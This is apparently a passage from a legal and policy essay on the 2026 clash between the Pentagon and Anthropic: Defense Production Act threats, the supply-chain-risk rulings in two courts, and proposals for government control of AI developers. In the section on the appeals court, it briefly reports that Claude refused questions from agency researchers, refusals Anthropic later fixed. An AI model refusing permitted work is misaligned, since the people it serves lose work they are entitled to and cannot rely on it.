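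In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept the language. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it did not. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

Anthropic's reason was that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, as the judge noted at the start of *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a reposted court order. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use and pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, WFMD reported. If so, the contract terms would have restricted the department little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who should decide. The department objected to a supplier having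 a say in which lawful operations it could carry out, while Anthropic did not want to rely on the government's view of what was lawful.

The department has a reasonable case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group allied with Trump, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of something as important as Claude. Commanders would not want to consult a company's lawyers before an operation. But this argument is more persuasive for vague restrictions than for two specific ones that the department knew about when it signed the contract.

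### Demanding an existing product or a new one

The day after Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein wrote that its legality depended on what the government would order Anthropic to do. The government might demand the existing Claude without the two contractual limits, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals.

If the government demanded the existing Claude, its lawyers could argue that they were asking for the same product, with the same weights, on different terms of sale. The text would give them a fairly strong argument, because the act's allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it had never sold an unrestricted version. The regulations also let companies reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet their regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.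 Rozenshtein thought that neither side was certain to win, but that the broad language on allocation arguably favored the government.

A retrained Claude would look much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things they do not normally make. Baker disagrees, and thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Title 10 clause supports him, because it expressly covers products that a manufacturer is merely "capable" of making. A court might infer that Congress deliberately left such words out of the Defense Production Act, or might find the act's definition of services broad enough without them.

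Rozenshtein compares compelled retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a judge refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI was relying on a general law about court orders, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case with a statute written to compel companies. But Anthropic could also object on free speech grounds, arguing that training a model involves editorial choices and that the government was forcing it to express values it rejected. The Supreme Court has protected some decisions by social media companies about what to display, but it has not ruled on the training of AI models.

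The distinction would be hard to apply. Developers update their models constantly, and a small adjustment that made Claude answer one kind of military question might seem more like customer service than a new product. Officials could also combine the two demands by taking the existing model without restrictions and retraining it themselves. Anthropic would then not be compelled to write anything, but officials would still need authority to obtain the weights, and they would need people able to do the retraining.

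Hegseth never had to defend his threat in court because he did not carry it out. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth might not need to carry it out, since a company that believes a threat may give in before anyone issues an order, but Anthropic did not give in.

### The supply-chain cases

On 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that the company was a supply-chain risk, which allowed the department to exclude it from military contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government had gone from threatening to compel Anthropic's services to banning them. While both threats were still open, Rozenshtein had pointed out that it is hard to argue both that a company's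 technology is too dangerous to use and that it is so essential the government must compel access to it.

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim". One of the measures had banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The supply-chain statute in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin found that it did not fit Anthropic. She also concluded that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements about AI.

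The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government on the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

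The statute before the appeals court refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that this did not require malice, though the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought it did. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's objection that an operation the department was considering would break the company's terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

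Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical note, points out that Anthropic later fixed the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov, the version for government use, after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The firm warns that on this reasoning, a cloud company that threatened to cut off a customer over unpaid bills might count as a security risk.

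The majority's reasoning also weakens the case for seizing a developer and leaving its managers in charge. If the military cannot rely on a model because the company that trained it disagrees with the military, compelling that company to train another would make the problem worse. The same people would train it, with a new reason to resent the military. The War Department could inspect the shells that came out of the Woods plant, but the Pentagon was concerned that it might discover a model's refusal only in the middle of an operation.

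The two rulings do not formally conflict on the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California injunction still blocks the broader designation and the related measures by other agencies, while the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. But the courts disagreed about the motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, whereas the appeals court thought the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

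On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September decision was still the latest ruling on 20 November.

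### How the dispute compares with a wartime seizure

A president could not honestly have made the findings that the 1943 act required, because there was no union dispute and nothing had interrupted production. Claude was working, and the military continued to use ClaudeGov after the designation.

S. A. Woods is a closer comparison. Its shell plant was in full production when the Army arrived, and the dispute was over terms the owner would not accept. But the War Labor Board, whose members represented employers, labor and the public, had already ruled on that dispute. No similar body ruled on the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon was the customer, wrote the new terms and chose the penalty for refusing them. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI instead, and that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military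 if Congress had done so.

Another difference is that the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. In 1941 the Army Air Forces could not quickly replace Air Associates as a supplier, and seized it. In 2026 other AI developers were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. By the time of Hegseth's threat, xAI had reportedly agreed to them for classified work, and OpenAI soon made its own agreement. The Pentagon could therefore realistically exclude Anthropic instead of compelling it. If one developer's model were far ahead of all the others, the government would lose more by excluding that developer and might be more tempted to take control of it.

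### Proposals for public control

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government was unlikely to nationalize AI developers outright. They expected it to gain control gradually by combining measures such as regulation, security requirements and government contracts. Gradual control would avoid several problems of a seizure. The company would keep its managers and most of its staff, and officials could learn how it worked before they had to give it difficult orders. The government could also withdraw a harmful measure without having to return a whole business.

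But gradual control would be harder to challenge and to end. Truman's order was a single document that the steel companies could take to court the next day. An AI developer that received a series of requests from its largest customer might never have one clear order to contest, and no sixty-day clause would apply. In the Anthropic dispute, the company could sue over the designation, but it would have had a much weaker case if the department had instead stopped renewing its contracts.

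In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court, so it avoids any question of compensation or forced work. An auditor with good access could also learn things that the Interior Department never learned about the Pewee mine. However, a company could ignore the auditor's advice or leave the accord, and would be most likely to do so when the advice was expensive to follow.

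The government could also take shares in companies, an approach that has had supporters in both parties. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in return for subsidies. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had earlier proposed that the public receive shares in subsidized chip companies, supported the deal. A similar stake in an AI developer would give taxpayers part of the profits without disturbing the staff, and if the government bought new shares, the developer could spend the money on chips.

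A stake that size would not give officials much control, though. At Intel the government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A majority stake would let it choose the directors, as it did at General Aniline, but those directors would still have to understand the research. Ownership would also give the government a financial interest in a company it was supposed to regulate. Officials might hesitate to delay a dangerous model if that would reduce the value of the government's shares, or favor their own company when awarding contracts.

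Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued for public ownership of AI in August 2026. For several years they have advocated models that public institutions would build and run as an alternative to commercial ones. If the government built its own model, it would not have to seize a company's weights, compensate shareholders or persuade hostile managers to cooperate. It could decide for itself what the model should refuse to do, and Congress could write those rules into the budget of the laboratory that built it.

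Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, opposes government ownership. He has long argued that people should generally be free to develop new technology without asking permission. One danger of a public model is that each new administration might change the model's answers to political questions. This objection is serious if the public model is the only one available, but weaker if people can still choose private ones.

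A public laboratory would also start without experienced staff. It would have to recruit from the same small group of researchers as OpenAI and Anthropic, probably at much lower pay, and compete for chips with companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even if it succeeded, officials would still need regulation, or one of the possession clauses that Congress wrote for factories, to have any power over a private developer whose model was dangerous.
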